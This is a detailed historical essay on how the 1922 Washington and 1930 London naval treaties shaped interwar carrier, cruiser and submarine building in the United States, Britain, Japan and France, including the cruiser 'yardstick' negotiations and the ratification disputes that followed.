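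| Power | Total allowed (tons) | Carriers that counted in early 1930 | Official tonnage used |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 135,000 | *Lexington*, *Saratoga*, *Langley* | 66,000, plus the *Langley* |
| British Empire | 135,000 | *Argus*, *Eagle*, *Hermes*, *Furious*, *Courageous*, *Glorious* | About 115,000 |
| Japan | 81,000 | *Akagi*, *Kaga* | About 54,000 |
| France | 60,000 | *Béarn* | About 22,000 |
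| Italy | 60,000 | None | 0 |

No navy had reached its carrier tonnage limit by 1930. Britain came closest because it had started earliest. Italy had doubled its allowance but had built no carriers.

Articles IX and X also limited carriers' guns. No gun could exceed 8 inches, and a carrier could have at most ten guns larger than 6 inches, or eight if the ship was over 27,000 tons. According to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on the naval history site Naval Gazing, the negotiators wanted to stop a navy from building a battleship with a flight deck and calling it a carrier.

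Article VIII classed every carrier built or under construction on 12 November 1921 as experimental, which meant that a navy could replace her at any age. Other carriers had to be twenty years old before they could be replaced. Tangredi (2021), in *Sizing the Carriers*, writes that the experimental label kept the *Langley* and the *Hosho* out of the tonnage count. The treaty text in *Foreign Relations of the United States* does not support that, since it allows the replacement only "within the total tonnage limit". The *Hosho* was exempt from the count because she displaced less than 10,000 tons, not because she was experimental.

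### Battle cruisers turned into carriers

Article IX made one exception to the 27,000-ton ceiling. Each power could build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, as long as it stayed within its total tonnage. To build them, it could use two capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The stated reason was to save money. The United States had six *Lexington*-class battle cruisers under construction, and the treaty forbade it to finish any of them as designed.

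According to Warship Projects' *Washington Cherry Trees I./ Part 3* (2017), the American navy was already planning to convert unfinished hulls into carriers by the summer of 1921, before the conference met, and the treaty simplified the choice by allowing only two conversions. The navy picked the two most advanced hulls, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. Early estimates put a new carrier at 27.1 million dollars and a conversion at 22.4 million, not counting the 6.7 million already spent on the hull, so converting would save 4.7 million. But *Fleet Carrier in Name or Fact?* (Alvey, 2023) reports that each ship ended up costing more than 40 million dollars, over twice the limit Congress had first set.

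The General Board issued its requirements on 17 February 1922, eleven days after the powers signed the treaty. A preliminary plan that the Naval Historical Center reproduces shows a ship 850 feet long at the waterline, with a speed of 34 knots and eight 8-inch guns, the most that Article IX permitted. The two carriers entered service in 1927. Each was designed to carry 78 aircraft, and on trials they reached 34.5 knots, faster than any American treaty cruiser of the 1920s.

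Tangredi calls the 135,000-ton limit a "godsend" for American naval aviation. Congress had never shown interest in a carrier fleet of that size, but the treaty let the navy argue that the country had to build up to the limit to match Britain. The argument worked slowly. After paying for the two conversions, Congress authorised only one more carrier before 1930, in the February 1929 law that also authorised fifteen cruisers. The United States still had plenty of unused carrier tonnage, so the cap cannot explain why Congress bought so many more cruisers than carriers.

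The treaty had more influence on the size of the first American carriers. Rear Admiral William Moffett, the head of naval aviation, welcomed the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, but he and other carrier supporters thought that many small ships would be more useful than a few large ones. They would hardly have asked for a new carrier of 33,000 tons. They got two because the Navy already had the hulls and could no longer finish them as battle cruisers. The fleet's exercises in the late 1920s then showed what large, fast carriers could do, most famously in 1929, when the *Saratoga* launched a mock attack on the Panama Canal. The treaty therefore sped up American carrier building and was the main reason the ships were so big.

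Japan chose to convert the battle cruisers *Amagi* and *Akagi*, its two most advanced, into aircraft carriers. In September 1923 the Great Kanto earthquake damaged the *Amagi*'s hull beyond repair. The navy replaced it with the *Kaga*, an unfinished battleship on which work had stopped the day before the treaty was signed. The *Akagi* was ready in March 1927 and the *Kaga* the next year. Japan declared both at 26,900 tons, just under the ordinary ceiling of 27,000, and gave each ten 7.9-inch guns. The treaty allowed only eight such guns on a carrier above that ceiling.

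As in the United States, the treaty cancelled the ships that Japan wanted and left the navy with hulls to use. The treaty does not explain how well Japan later used them. *Japan's "Carrier Revolution" in the Interwar Period*, a dissertation, acknowledges that technology and the outside world gave the navy an initial push, but argues that organisational changes were critical in speeding up development. Senior officers set up a naval aviation department and created a career path for airmen, neither of which the treaty required. Italy had the same legal right to carriers as France but did not use it.

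Britain's case was different because it was already committed to carriers, and the treaty mostly just allowed it to continue. Britain had begun turning the *Furious* into a carrier in 1917, and the carrier *Eagle* had started out as a battleship for Chile. The treaty's tables of ships to be scrapped did not include the *Furious*, *Courageous* or *Glorious*, which were wartime ships with a few very heavy guns and thin armour. Britain converted the *Courageous* and *Glorious* between 1924 and 1930, at about 22,500 tons each, so it did not need the 33,000-ton exception. The treaty may have encouraged these two conversions, because the ships carried 15-inch guns and would have been hard to keep as cruisers.

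The French *Béarn* did not need the exception either. France began her as a battleship in 1914 and launched her in 1920. That year, naval airmen practised landing on a temporary deck on the unfinished hull. She became a carrier of about 22,000 tons in 1927, with a top speed of only 21.5 knots. The scrapping rule in Article II did not apply to her, since it named only the United States, the British Empire and Japan. France had some 38,000 tons of carrier tonnage left and did not begin another carrier until 1938.

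### The disputed 3,000 tons

American designers could not get the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* down to 33,000 tons, and each finished ship would displace nearly 36,000. One proposal was to remove half the machinery, which would have reduced the weight but made the ships about seven knots slower. The navy would not accept that speed and instead looked for a way to get extra tonnage under the treaty.

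The United States found extra tonnage for its carriers in the treaty's allowance of 3,000 tons per ship for protecting old ships against aircraft and submarines. The clause covered the capital ships and carriers that a power retained, and let a navy add deck armour or bulges (extra compartments along the hull that absorb the explosion of a torpedo) to "existing tonnage". The United States held that this included ships under conversion, so each carrier could have 33,000 tons under Article IX and 3,000 more for protection.

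The American case for this reading was weak, but no other power pressed the matter. The clause dealt with reconstructing ships that a power had retained, and its apparent purpose was to let navies modernise old ships in mid-life. The *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* were unfinished, and Article IX set a specific maximum of 33,000 tons for converting such hulls into carriers. If the extra 3,000 tons were available from the start, the real maximum was 36,000 and the lower figure meant very little. In favour of the American reading, the clause mentioned carriers as well as capital ships, the two hulls existed when the treaty was signed, and they did have elaborate protection against torpedoes.

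According to Naval Gazing, the navy listed the two carriers at 33,000 tons each "with an asterisk" for nearly their whole careers. Unlike the Japanese with the *Myoko* class, the Americans had an open legal argument for the excess. But the lower figure still left them 6,000 more tons to build with. On paper the carriers used 66,000 tons of the American allowance and left 69,000, while at their true displacement they would have used 72,000 and left 63,000.

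### What the Americans did with 69,000 tons

The navy based its next carrier design on this subtraction. Moffett proposed five carriers of 13,800 tons each, which would use exactly the remaining 69,000 tons. Without the disputed allowance, the navy would have had 63,000 tons left, enough for only four carriers of that size.

There were other reasons for choosing 13,800 tons besides division. Moffett argued that several small carriers had more flight deck in total than a few large ones, and 13,800 tons was about the smallest displacement on which designers could fit a deck of acceptable length. The *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* had also been expensive. Designers had considered both large and small carriers as early as 1923. Shipscribe lists a protected carrier of 29,250 tons from February of that year, with nine 8-inch guns and a speed of 27 knots, and one of 13,000 tons from April. The larger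 figure probably included fuel, since the treaty ceiling was 27,000 tons without it.

According to the US Navy magazine Naval Aviation News, the navy planned in 1927 to build one 13,800-ton carrier a year. The president approved the plan on the last day of that year. Congress authorised the first ship, the *Ranger*, but repeatedly refused the rest. As built, the ship displaced about 14,500 tons, had a speed of 29 knots and little armour, and at first lacked catapults and torpedo storage.

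Historians disagree about how much the *Ranger*'s small size hurt her performance. Tangredi treats her as a failed experiment. Navy studies before and during her design estimated that another 4,000 tons would let a carrier operate fifteen more aircraft, and she could not easily take the larger aircraft that came later. Alvey replies that this reputation rests on a few secondary works that cite one another and on one letter from 1931 quoted out of context. Wartime orders show that the navy considered her fit to fight in the Pacific. Alvey agrees, however, that the treaty and the budget made her smaller than the navy wanted.

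By the time Congress was willing to pay for more carriers, the navy preferred ships of about 20,000 tons, which it considered better value than smaller ones. It built two of them, the *Yorktown* and the *Enterprise*, and then the *Wasp*, which was only 14,700 tons because that was all the tonnage left under the cap. Together with the *Ranger*, these ships came to about 68,900 tons. The cap clearly restricted American carrier building, but only in the 1930s.

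Moffett also looked for ways to carry aircraft at sea without counting toward the treaty's carrier total. He thought seven carriers were too few, and proposed eight "flying deck cruisers" of 10,000 tons each, with guns forward and a flight deck covering most of the ship behind the bridge. The treaty defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons built exclusively to carry aircraft. These hybrids met neither condition, so they would have counted as cruisers, whose total tonnage the treaty did not limit. The General Board rejected the idea in 1925, and although some officers later revived it, the navy never built one.

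### The *Ryujo* and carriers below 10,000 tons

The same definition left a simpler gap. It excluded ships of 10,000 tons or less, even those that did nothing but carry aircraft, so a navy could build as many of them as it liked. The British government acknowledged this publicly in February 1928, when a member of parliament asked whether the carrier totals covered ships of every size. William Bridgeman, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, answered that they covered only ships above 10,000 tons and confirmed that the treaty permitted smaller ones (Hansard, 1928).

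Japan had the strongest reason to use the gap. The *Akagi* and the *Kaga* officially took up 53,800 tons of Japan's 81,000-ton carrier allowance, leaving 27,200, enough for one full-size carrier. In November 1929, the navy laid down the *Ryujo*, designed to displace only 8,000 tonnes (about 7,900 tons) so that she would not count toward the total. Her designers kept the hull light, with almost no armour and a single hangar.

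The navy then doubled her planned capacity to 48 aircraft. That required a second hangar above the first, which raised the height of her sides amidships from 4.6 metres to 14.9. The added height on a narrow, light hull left her with very little stability in rough seas. She could store 48 aircraft but operate only 37 at once.

After another top-heavy Japanese warship capsized in March 1934, the navy docked the *Ryujo*, strengthened her keel and added ballast and bulges. A typhoon damaged her the following year and led to more alterations. By 1936 her standard displacement was about 10,400 tons, so a safe version of the ship was too heavy for the exemption for small carriers that she was designed to use. The London treaty of 1930 had already ended that exemption, and Japan completed no other ships of her kind.

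The treaty explains the *Ryujo*'s size and many of her flaws, but Japan would have wanted more carriers anyway. The gap in the rules for carriers under 10,000 tons was also less useful than the freedom to build cruisers. A navy could build the most powerful cruiser the rules allowed at 10,000 tons, while a carrier below that limit had to give up speed, protection or aircraft.

### Submarines

After France refused to accept a submarine limit below 90,000 tons in 1921, the conference set no limit on total submarine tonnage. In April 1922, ten weeks after the signing, the French parliament voted money for twelve submarines. A programme ready so soon must have been largely planned before the treaty.

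France's early orders were for nine *Requin*-class submarines of about 1,100 tons, suitable for service overseas, and twelve of about 600 tons for use nearer home. By far the largest group was the *Redoutable* class, of which France ordered 31 in its yearly programmes from 1924 to 1930. Each displaced about 1,500 tonnes on the surface and could travel some 10,000 nautical miles at 10 knots, far enough to operate from distant colonies or attack an enemy's ocean trade. The class totalled about 46,000 tons, a little over half the tonnage France had demanded at Washington.

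Hughes's compromise of December 1921 would have frozen the French submarine fleet at 31,500 tons, and 21 boats of the *Redoutable* class would have used up that total. The treaty set no total for submarines, so France could build more. But the limit on battleships did not push France into submarines. The treaty allowed France to begin new capital ships in 1927 and 1929, and according to Naval Gazing, it did not do so. France was either short of money or preferred to build something else, and it built the submarines its delegates had argued for in 1921.

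Japan concentrated on submarines that could cross the Pacific. Between April 1921 and the middle of 1929 it laid down 22 large submarines and some smaller ones. Most of the large ones were *Kaidai* ("large fleet") boats, meant to be fast enough to operate with the battle fleet. Four were minelayers. The four *Junsen* ("cruiser") submarines, *I-1* to *I-4*, displaced about 2,000 tons and had a range of some 24,000 nautical miles at 10 knots, so they could sail to the American coast, patrol there and return without refuelling.

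German technology was the immediate source of these long ranges. Japan received seven German submarines after the war and based the *Junsen* boats on plans for a large wartime type built to attack shipping far out in the Atlantic. It had laid down its first *Kaidai* boat seven months before the Washington conference opened. The treaty then gave the navy another reason to continue, because long-range submarines suited its plan to wear down the larger American fleet as it crossed the Pacific. By the end of 1931 the navy expected to have about 78,000 tons of submarines, compared with the 54,000 that Hughes's original plan would have allowed.

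The treaty probably sped up a Japanese submarine programme that had already begun. That programme was still much smaller than the cruiser programme. The 22 large submarines totalled roughly 35,000 tons, while Japan's twelve cruisers with 8-inch guns had a nominal displacement of about 108,000 tons.

Some navies also tried to combine the submarine with the cruiser. Britain laid down the *X1*, a very large submarine with four 5.2-inch guns, in November 1921, days before its delegates went to Washington to argue for abolishing submarines. France went further with the *Surcouf*, laid down in 1927 and launched in 1929. It displaced 2,880 tons by the treaty's measure and carried torpedoes, two 8-inch guns in a watertight turret, and a small seaplane in a hangar. The seaplane could search for merchant ships and help aim the guns at targets the crew could not see from the low deck.

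The *Surcouf* was the only submarine to carry 8-inch guns, the largest the treaty allowed on a submarine. French factories were already making them for the new 10,000-ton cruisers, and the navy used the same model for her. Her displacement was less than a third of the maximum. Germany had sent large gun-armed submarines against Atlantic shipping during the war, so the idea did not come from the treaty, but the treaty did limit the size of the gun. In 1918 Britain had completed a submarine, the *M1*, with a single 12-inch gun from a battleship, and under Article XII no power could lay down another like her.

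## How did the 1930 London treaty try to limit the remaining ships?

The London Naval Treaty set a total tonnage for each type of auxiliary ship in the American, British and Japanese navies. Cruiser limits were the hardest to settle. Britain wanted many small cruisers and the United States wanted fewer large ones, so a single limit on cruiser tonnage would suit one country better than the other. A 1927 conference at Geneva broke down over this disagreement. At London in 1930, the negotiators divided cruisers into two groups by gun size and set a separate limit for each.

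### The failure at Geneva

President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four Washington powers to Geneva in 1927 to extend the limits to auxiliary ships. *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933* (Price, 1989) reports that France and Italy agreed only to send observers. France preferred global tonnage, a single total that each navy could divide among types of ship as it liked. A navy that built more cruisers would then have had to give up other ships. Britain, the United States and Japan defended separate limits for each type, the method they had used for battleships.

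Delegates from these three countries met from 20 June to 4 August. Hugh Gibson, an American ambassador, proposed extending the 5:5:3 ratio to all auxiliary ships. Braisted gives his cruiser figures as 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan. The British replied that they needed at least 70 cruisers. According to Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), they proposed two classes to make so many affordable: 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns, in strictly limited numbers, and 7,500-ton ships with 6-inch guns. Rear Admiral Hilary Jones, the leading American naval expert on arms limitation, found that the British plan would come to about 600,000 tons, twice the upper figure in Gibson's proposal.

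Britain could refuel small cruisers at bases along its trade routes. The United States had few bases in the Pacific, and the General Board feared that dividing cruisers into classes would force the country to build small, short-range ships it did not want. But a low limit on total tonnage, with no division into classes, would have been worse for Britain. A total of 300,000 tons spread over 70 ships came to less than 4,300 tons each, while the Americans could have put the same tonnage into 30 ships of 10,000 tons.

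The two sides came closer on total tonnage. Jones went up to 400,000 tons, the highest figure the General Board thought would still limit anything, and Time magazine reported that both delegations could accept 450,000 as a basis. They still disagreed about guns. Jones assumed that the United States could build 25 ships with 8-inch guns, the type Britain most wanted to restrict. Price notes that the delegates did agree on limits for destroyers and submarines, much like those of 1930, so the conference broke up over cruisers. According to *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference*, the governments concluded that technical specialists could not reach an agreement and should only advise in future.

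### The American cruiser act

According to Hall, relations between Britain and the United States were at their lowest after Geneva, and the British made them worse in 1928 by reaching a tentative agreement with France to limit cruisers with 8-inch guns but not smaller ones. This would have restricted only the type the United States wanted, and the General Board called it "totally unacceptable".

Congress responded on 13 February 1929 by authorising fifteen more cruisers and a carrier. *An Act To authorize the construction of certain naval vessels* (1929) allowed the navy to begin five cruisers in each of three fiscal years, at up to 17 million dollars each. The act called them light cruisers, but the navy meant to build 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns. With the eight authorised in 1924, they would give the United States 23 heavy cruisers. The country also had ten *Omaha*-class ships with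 6-inch guns, and Braisted puts the whole force at just over 300,000 tons, the upper limit of the American proposal at Geneva.

Congress also asked the president to encourage an international agreement and let him suspend construction of any of the ships if he got one. The United States could therefore offer to give up cruisers it had not begun, whereas in 1921 Hughes had offered to give up battleships on which the country had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

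### The yardstick

Herbert Hoover became president in March 1929 and looked for a way around the disagreement over types. On 22 April Gibson spoke to a League of Nations commission drafting a general disarmament treaty. According to the text at the American Presidency Project, he suggested comparing unlike ships by "equivalent tonnage", based on their age, displacement and gun calibre. The press called this the yardstick. It would convert every cruiser into tons of one standard type, so that a fleet of many small ships and a fleet of fewer large ones could be declared equal.

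The commission adjourned without debating the plan, as Time reported, but Ramsay MacDonald took it up when he became British prime minister in June. He had campaigned on lower naval spending, and he accepted parity with the United States in cruisers, which Britain had refused in 1921. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, described the yardstick on 11 July in a telegram to his ambassador in London, Charles Dawes, published in the U.S. Department of State's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)* (1929). He wanted to count displacement, guns and age but not armour or speed, and did not expect "a mathematical nicety". In another telegram that month, also published by the department, he proposed the new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns as the standard. The two fleets would be equal in 1936, by which time many old British ships would have reached the end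 of their service.

Jones had already given Hoover a formula:

E = D × A × G

Here E is the ship's fighting value, D her displacement, A a factor for age and G a factor for guns. A new ship had an age factor of 1, which fell by 0.02 a year, so a twenty-year-old cruiser kept 60 per cent of her value. A 6-inch gun would have counted as 0.75 of an 8-inch gun by calibre alone. Jones rated it at 0.96, because it fired faster and he thought it just as effective at normal battle ranges.

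The General Board objected that a navy's strength depended on what each type of ship had to do, which no formula could capture. When Stimson pressed for one anyway, the Board recommended leaving out guns and using E = D × A, where

A = 1 − (n − 2)(n + 7)/K

In this formula n is the ship's age in years and K is a number from a table that the Board supplied. The Board reckoned that a cruiser kept half its value at twenty years, which makes K 972. A ten-year-old cruiser of 7,500 tons with 6-inch guns counts as 5,760 tons by Jones's method and about 6,450 by the Board's, or 12 per cent more. A difference of this size mattered, because 10 per cent of the cruiser fleet that Britain eventually asked for was about 34,000 tons, more than the tonnage the two governments were still arguing over that autumn.

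The Americans never told the British what values they used. In a July message published by the U.S. Department of State, MacDonald complained that little could be done without the yardstick. The negotiations moved ahead anyway by ordinary bargaining. Late that month he asked for 60 cruisers, fifteen of them with 8-inch guns. In August he came down to 50, and in September he put their total at 339,000 tons. Stimson had hoped for 200,000 to 250,000. MacDonald pointed out that parity would mean an American increase, since most British cruisers were already afloat and most American ones were still only planned.

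MacDonald would accept eighteen American heavy cruisers against Britain's fifteen, but the General Board wanted 23, and later 21. MacDonald objected that if the Americans had 23, Japan would demand sixteen, one more than Britain. Price attributes the sixteen to the 5:5:3 ratio, but that would have given Japan only fourteen. Sixteen is 70 per cent of 23, so MacDonald was apparently allowing for the higher ratio that Japan wanted. With eighteen American ships, 70 per cent would give Japan about thirteen, and he hoped to persuade Japan to accept twelve.

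Hoover called the General Board to the White House on 11 September. He had its secretary apply the yardstick to the proposed British fleet and calculate the American equivalent, which was 21 heavy cruisers, the ten *Omaha*s and five new light cruisers. Adding the gun factor reduced the five new light cruisers only to four and a half. Hoover thought the admirals had agreed that this was parity, but that afternoon they said they had only confirmed the arithmetic. By evening they had accepted a fleet with five new light cruisers, but still insisted on 21 heavy ones.

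That left a difference of three ships. President Hoover told reporters that the question was whether 30,000 tons of American cruisers should be three ships with 8-inch guns or four or five with 6-inch guns (Hoover, 1929, *The President's News Conference*). Dawes said in November that the gap was 30,000 tons out of a combined 2,400,000, or 1.25 per cent, according to the United Press Association's *Naval Parity*. The comparison was no less political with the yardstick. In December the British naval journalist Hector Bywater used it to argue that the Royal Navy was weaker than the American navy in everything except small cruisers, as Papers Past's *Powers Navy Strength* reports, while American naval officers had been saying the opposite.

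Both leaders also slowed their building programmes while they talked. After MacDonald suspended two cruisers, Hoover delayed some of the ships that Congress had authorised in February. Critics said he had no power to do so before a treaty existed. According to Time's *Curtailment & Limitation*, the White House relied on a different clause, which let the navy begin a ship one fiscal year late.

### The settlement at London

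All five Washington powers came to London in January 1930. Stimson led the American delegation, and Hoover chose Admiral William Pratt as its chief naval adviser. Pratt thought war with Britain impossible and wanted some cruisers with 6-inch guns anyway. Jones, who also went, argued that the United States needed 21 heavy cruisers to make up for Britain's bases and its much larger merchant fleet, which it could arm in wartime. Captain A. H. Van Keuren, a naval constructor whom Pratt had brought, called the 10,000-ton cruiser "an artificial type" with too little protection.

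The American delegation accepted eighteen heavy cruisers in early February. In exchange, it doubled the planned allowance for new American light cruisers from 35,000 to 70,000 tons. The treaty does not mention the yardstick, which Stimson by then thought futile. Jones, who believed he might have invented it, said it had been meant only for particular programmes at a particular time.

Japan wanted 70 per cent of American strength, especially in heavy cruisers, but Britain would not agree to that many. The American senator David Reed and the Japanese ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo worked out a compromise in private. Japan would keep its twelve heavy cruisers, about 60 per cent of the American tonnage, while the United States would postpone building its last three. Japan would get about 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines. Pratt agreed because he doubted that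 Congress would pay for the last three cruisers any sooner.

Italy demanded equality with France, and France refused, so the negotiators could not include either country in the new totals. All five powers signed the treaty on 22 April, but Part III, which limited the tonnage of auxiliary ships, applied only to the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan.

### The limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines

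Article 15 defined a cruiser as any surface warship, other than a capital ship or carrier, that displaced more than 1,850 tons or carried a gun above 5.1 inches. Smaller ships with smaller guns were destroyers. The article then divided cruisers into sub-category (a), heavy cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, and sub-category (b), light cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less. The two groups differed only in their guns, since a light cruiser could still displace 10,000 tons.

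The next article limited the tonnage each navy could have on 31 December 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). It also capped the number of heavy cruisers. The totals and percentages below are calculated from its figures.

| Category | United States (tons) | British Commonwealth (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
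| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) | 60.2% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| All four | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

Japan came within 1,290 tons of 70 per cent overall, a difference smaller than one large destroyer. Without submarines, its share would have been 66.4 per cent.

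Under the treaty, Britain and Japan could not start any more heavy cruisers. Britain was allowed fifteen, and the Commonwealth had already built or begun that many, thirteen of 10,000 tons and two smaller. Japan's twelve were also complete or under construction. The United States had laid down ten and could go on to eighteen, five fewer than Congress had authorised. The treaty left the American navy room to grow while keeping the Japanese navy close to its existing size. In July 1930, according to Price, the American navy was 153,698 tons below its treaty maximum and the Japanese navy 5,728 tons below.

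Article 18 delayed that growth. The United States planned to complete fifteen heavy cruisers by 1935. It could not begin the sixteenth before 1933 or complete it before 1936, and it could not complete the seventeenth before 1937 or the eighteenth before 1938, after the tonnage limits expired. Japan's 108,400 tons would equal 72 per cent of American heavy-cruiser tonnage with fifteen American ships in service, and 68 per cent with sixteen. The ratio would fall to 60 per cent only if a later treaty kept the same limits.

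### How the treaty made the two cruiser fleets equal

Under the main limits, the United States could have 323,500 tons of cruisers and Britain 339,000. The Americans accepted 15,500 fewer tons than Britain in exchange for three more heavy cruisers. The United States could have 33,200 more tons of heavy cruisers, while Britain could have 48,700 more tons of light ones, so the negotiators were treating a ton of heavy cruiser as worth about a ton and a half of light cruiser.

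The United States could also choose equal tonnage. Article 18 let it give up any of its last three heavy cruisers and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each. If it gave up all three, it would have:

- 150,000 tons of heavy cruisers;
- 143,500 + (3 × 15,166) = 188,998 tons of light cruisers;
- 338,998 tons of cruisers in all.

This total is two tons below Britain's. The negotiators evidently started from equal totals and worked back to an exchange rate of 15,166 tons per heavy cruiser. With only fifteen heavy cruisers and its ordinary allowance of light ones, the United States would have had 293,500 tons, 45,500 fewer than Britain. Dividing that gap among the three heavy cruisers given up yields 15,166 tons each, rounded down.

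That rate, 1.52 tons of light cruiser for each ton of heavy cruiser, was far higher than Jones's estimate of the guns implied. If a 6-inch gun was worth 0.96 of an 8-inch gun, 10,000 tons of heavy cruiser should have been worth only about 10,400 tons of new light cruiser. The treaty's more generous rate for countries that chose the smaller gun reflected how much light cruiser tonnage Britain would concede to reduce the number of American heavy cruisers.

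### Rules on transfers and replacements

Article 17 let navies transfer unused tonnage only between light cruisers and destroyers, and not into heavy cruisers or submarines. A transfer could not exceed 10 per cent of the total tonnage allowed in the category receiving it, so the United States could move at most 14,350 tons from destroyers into light cruisers.

A government could also have tried to gain a heavy cruiser by scrapping an old light one and building a heavy replacement. Article 19 allowed replacement within a "category" but did not make clear whether light and heavy cruisers were one category or two. In May and June 1930 the United States exchanged diplomatic notes with Japan and Britain confirming that a navy could replace an old ship only within the same sub-category. The British recorded a special case for their *Effingham* class, whose 7.5-inch guns made them heavy cruisers.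 Britain could scrap two of them in 1936 and count them toward its allowance for new ships with 6-inch guns.

The treaty also limited how quickly navies could replace their ships. A cruiser begun after 1919 had to be twenty years old before a navy could replace her, and one begun earlier had to be sixteen. Submarines had to be thirteen. Britain could complete no more than 91,000 tons of replacement cruisers by the end of 1936, apart from those already under construction. No more than 16 per cent of a navy's destroyer tonnage could be in ships above 1,500 tons, to prevent navies from building only large destroyers.

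The treaty gave less attention to battleships. The five powers extended the building holiday to the end of 1936, although France and Italy could still build the ships that the Washington treaty had allowed them in 1927 and 1929. The three largest navies agreed to dispose of a total of nine old capital ships, which left the United States and Britain with fifteen each and Japan with nine.

### Small carriers, large submarines and notices of new ships

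Article 3 closed the loophole Japan had used for the *Ryujo* by redefining a carrier as any surface warship designed exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". Small carriers therefore counted toward each navy's carrier tonnage limit under the Washington treaty. Article 4 barred guns above 6.1 inches on carriers of 10,000 tons or less, so that navies could not build heavy cruisers disguised as carriers. Britain wanted to cut the American and British carrier limits from 135,000 tons each to 100,000, but Stimson refused, partly on the advice of Moffett and other supporters of naval aviation.

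Moffett also got a rule that let a navy put flight decks on cruisers without counting them as carriers, as long as these ships made up no more than a quarter of its cruiser tonnage. The American cruiser allowance was 323,500 tons, so the limit was 80,875 tons, enough for eight ships of 10,000 tons.

Article 7 limited submarines to 2,000 tons and 5.1-inch guns. Each power could also have three larger ones of up to 2,800 tons with 6.1-inch guns, and France could keep the *Surcouf*, with her 8-inch guns, as one of its three. The treaty defined a submarine's standard displacement as her weight on the surface without fuel, fresh water or ballast, which removed the confusion in the British and American figures of 1921. Another part of the treaty, which had no expiry date, required submarines to follow the same rules as surface ships when they attacked merchant vessels. They normally had to put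 a vessel's crew and passengers in a place of safety before sinking her.

Before 1930, navies did not have to tell anyone about new cruisers. Article 10 of the treaty required each power to notify the others within a month of laying down or completing a cruiser, destroyer or submarine. The notice had to give the ship's classification, standard displacement, length, beam, draught and largest gun. Because the rule covered ships completed after the treaty took effect, it also applied to Japan's overweight *Takao* class, which was still under construction. A foreign navy could check whether the reported dimensions fit the reported weight and ask questions if they did not. But the treaty provided for no inspections, so a government that misreported a ship's displacement could also misreport its draught.

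### The ships and navies that remained free

France and Italy could still build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as they liked. The old limits on individual cruisers still applied to them, and the new limits on submarines would apply once they ratified the treaty. Only the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan deposited their ratifications on 27 October 1930, when the treaty took effect. Article 21 let any of these three powers exceed its limits if construction by a country outside the three threatened its security. Britain worried most about French and Italian building.

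Article 8 placed no limit on surface warships of 600 tons or less, whatever their speed or weapons. It also exempted ships between 600 and 2,000 tons if they had no torpedoes, a designed speed of no more than 20 knots, no gun above 6.1 inches and no more than four guns above 3 inches. These conditions kept them from serving as destroyers, which needed speed and torpedoes. Supply ships and other naval vessels not built for fighting were also exempt if they stayed within similar restrictions.

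### Ratification in the United States

Most senior American naval officers opposed the treaty. The Senate's Naval Affairs Committee heard 25 witnesses in May 1930, whose testimony filled about 1,500 pages, according to a U.S. Senate report. Every member of the General Board testified against the treaty. Rear Admiral Henry Hough complained that the United States had given up the right to build the ships it needed and had raised Japan's ratio without regaining the right to fortify its Pacific bases. One admiral who favoured the heavy cruiser admitted under questioning that he had never been aboard one. Pratt replied to the treaty's critics that no navy had tested 8-inch cruisers in battle, and that 6-inch guns would be more useful against destroyers at night or in poor visibility.

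Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell, who supported the treaty, argued that it must be about as fair as possible, since critics in Britain and Japan were attacking it as bitterly as those in the United States. Churchill said it formally accepted inferior sea power for Britain, while an American senator said it would let Britain destroy the whole American fleet. Churchill and the senator cannot both have been right, though complaints on all sides do not prove that a treaty is fair. Hoover said the treaty would save the United States a billion dollars. He called the Senate into special session in July, and it approved the treaty by 58 votes to 9.

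### The crisis in Japan

In Japan the treaty led to a dispute over whether the cabinet or the navy had the authority to decide the size of the fleet. The Naval General Staff had set three goals for the London conference: 70 per cent of American strength in auxiliary ships overall, 70 per cent in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. The treaty almost met the first goal but missed the other two. It gave Japan equality in submarines, but Price notes that the 52,700-ton limit enraged the staff, whose plan for wearing down an American fleet depended on having about 50 per cent more tonnage.

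Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi approved the terms on 1 April 1930 over the objections of Admiral Kato Kanji, the chief of the Naval General Staff. Hamaguchi wanted to cut spending and keep good relations with Britain and the United States. The navy had been the largest item in Japan's budget after the First World War, according to *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994). Fanning adds that cabinets had difficulty overruling the armed forces because the constitution let military leaders appeal to the emperor without going through the prime minister.

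Kato and the main opposition party accused Hamaguchi of infringing the emperor's right of supreme command. They argued that the size of the fleet could not be separated from its war plans, and that the cabinet could not decide it without the staff's consent. The government replied that armaments also involved treaties and taxes, for which ministers were responsible. The constitution did not clearly support either side. It gave the emperor command of the armed forces in one article and the power to set their peacetime strength in another, but did not specify who should advise him on their strength.

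Japan's military case against the treaty was stronger for the years after 1936 than for the years before. Until then the United States could complete at most sixteen heavy cruisers against Japan's twelve. The United States already had authority to build 23, and without a treaty Japan would have needed sixteen to keep a 70 per cent ratio. But the treaty made Japan stop building heavy cruisers while the Americans caught up, which Braisted considers perhaps its greatest advantage for the American navy. The Japanese delegates had secured some protection, because the powers were to meet again in 1935 and Article 23 provided that nothing in the treaty would prejudice any country's position there. Officers who thought Japan would lose a war at 60 per cent saw the right to reopen the question as poor compensation for ships they could not begin.

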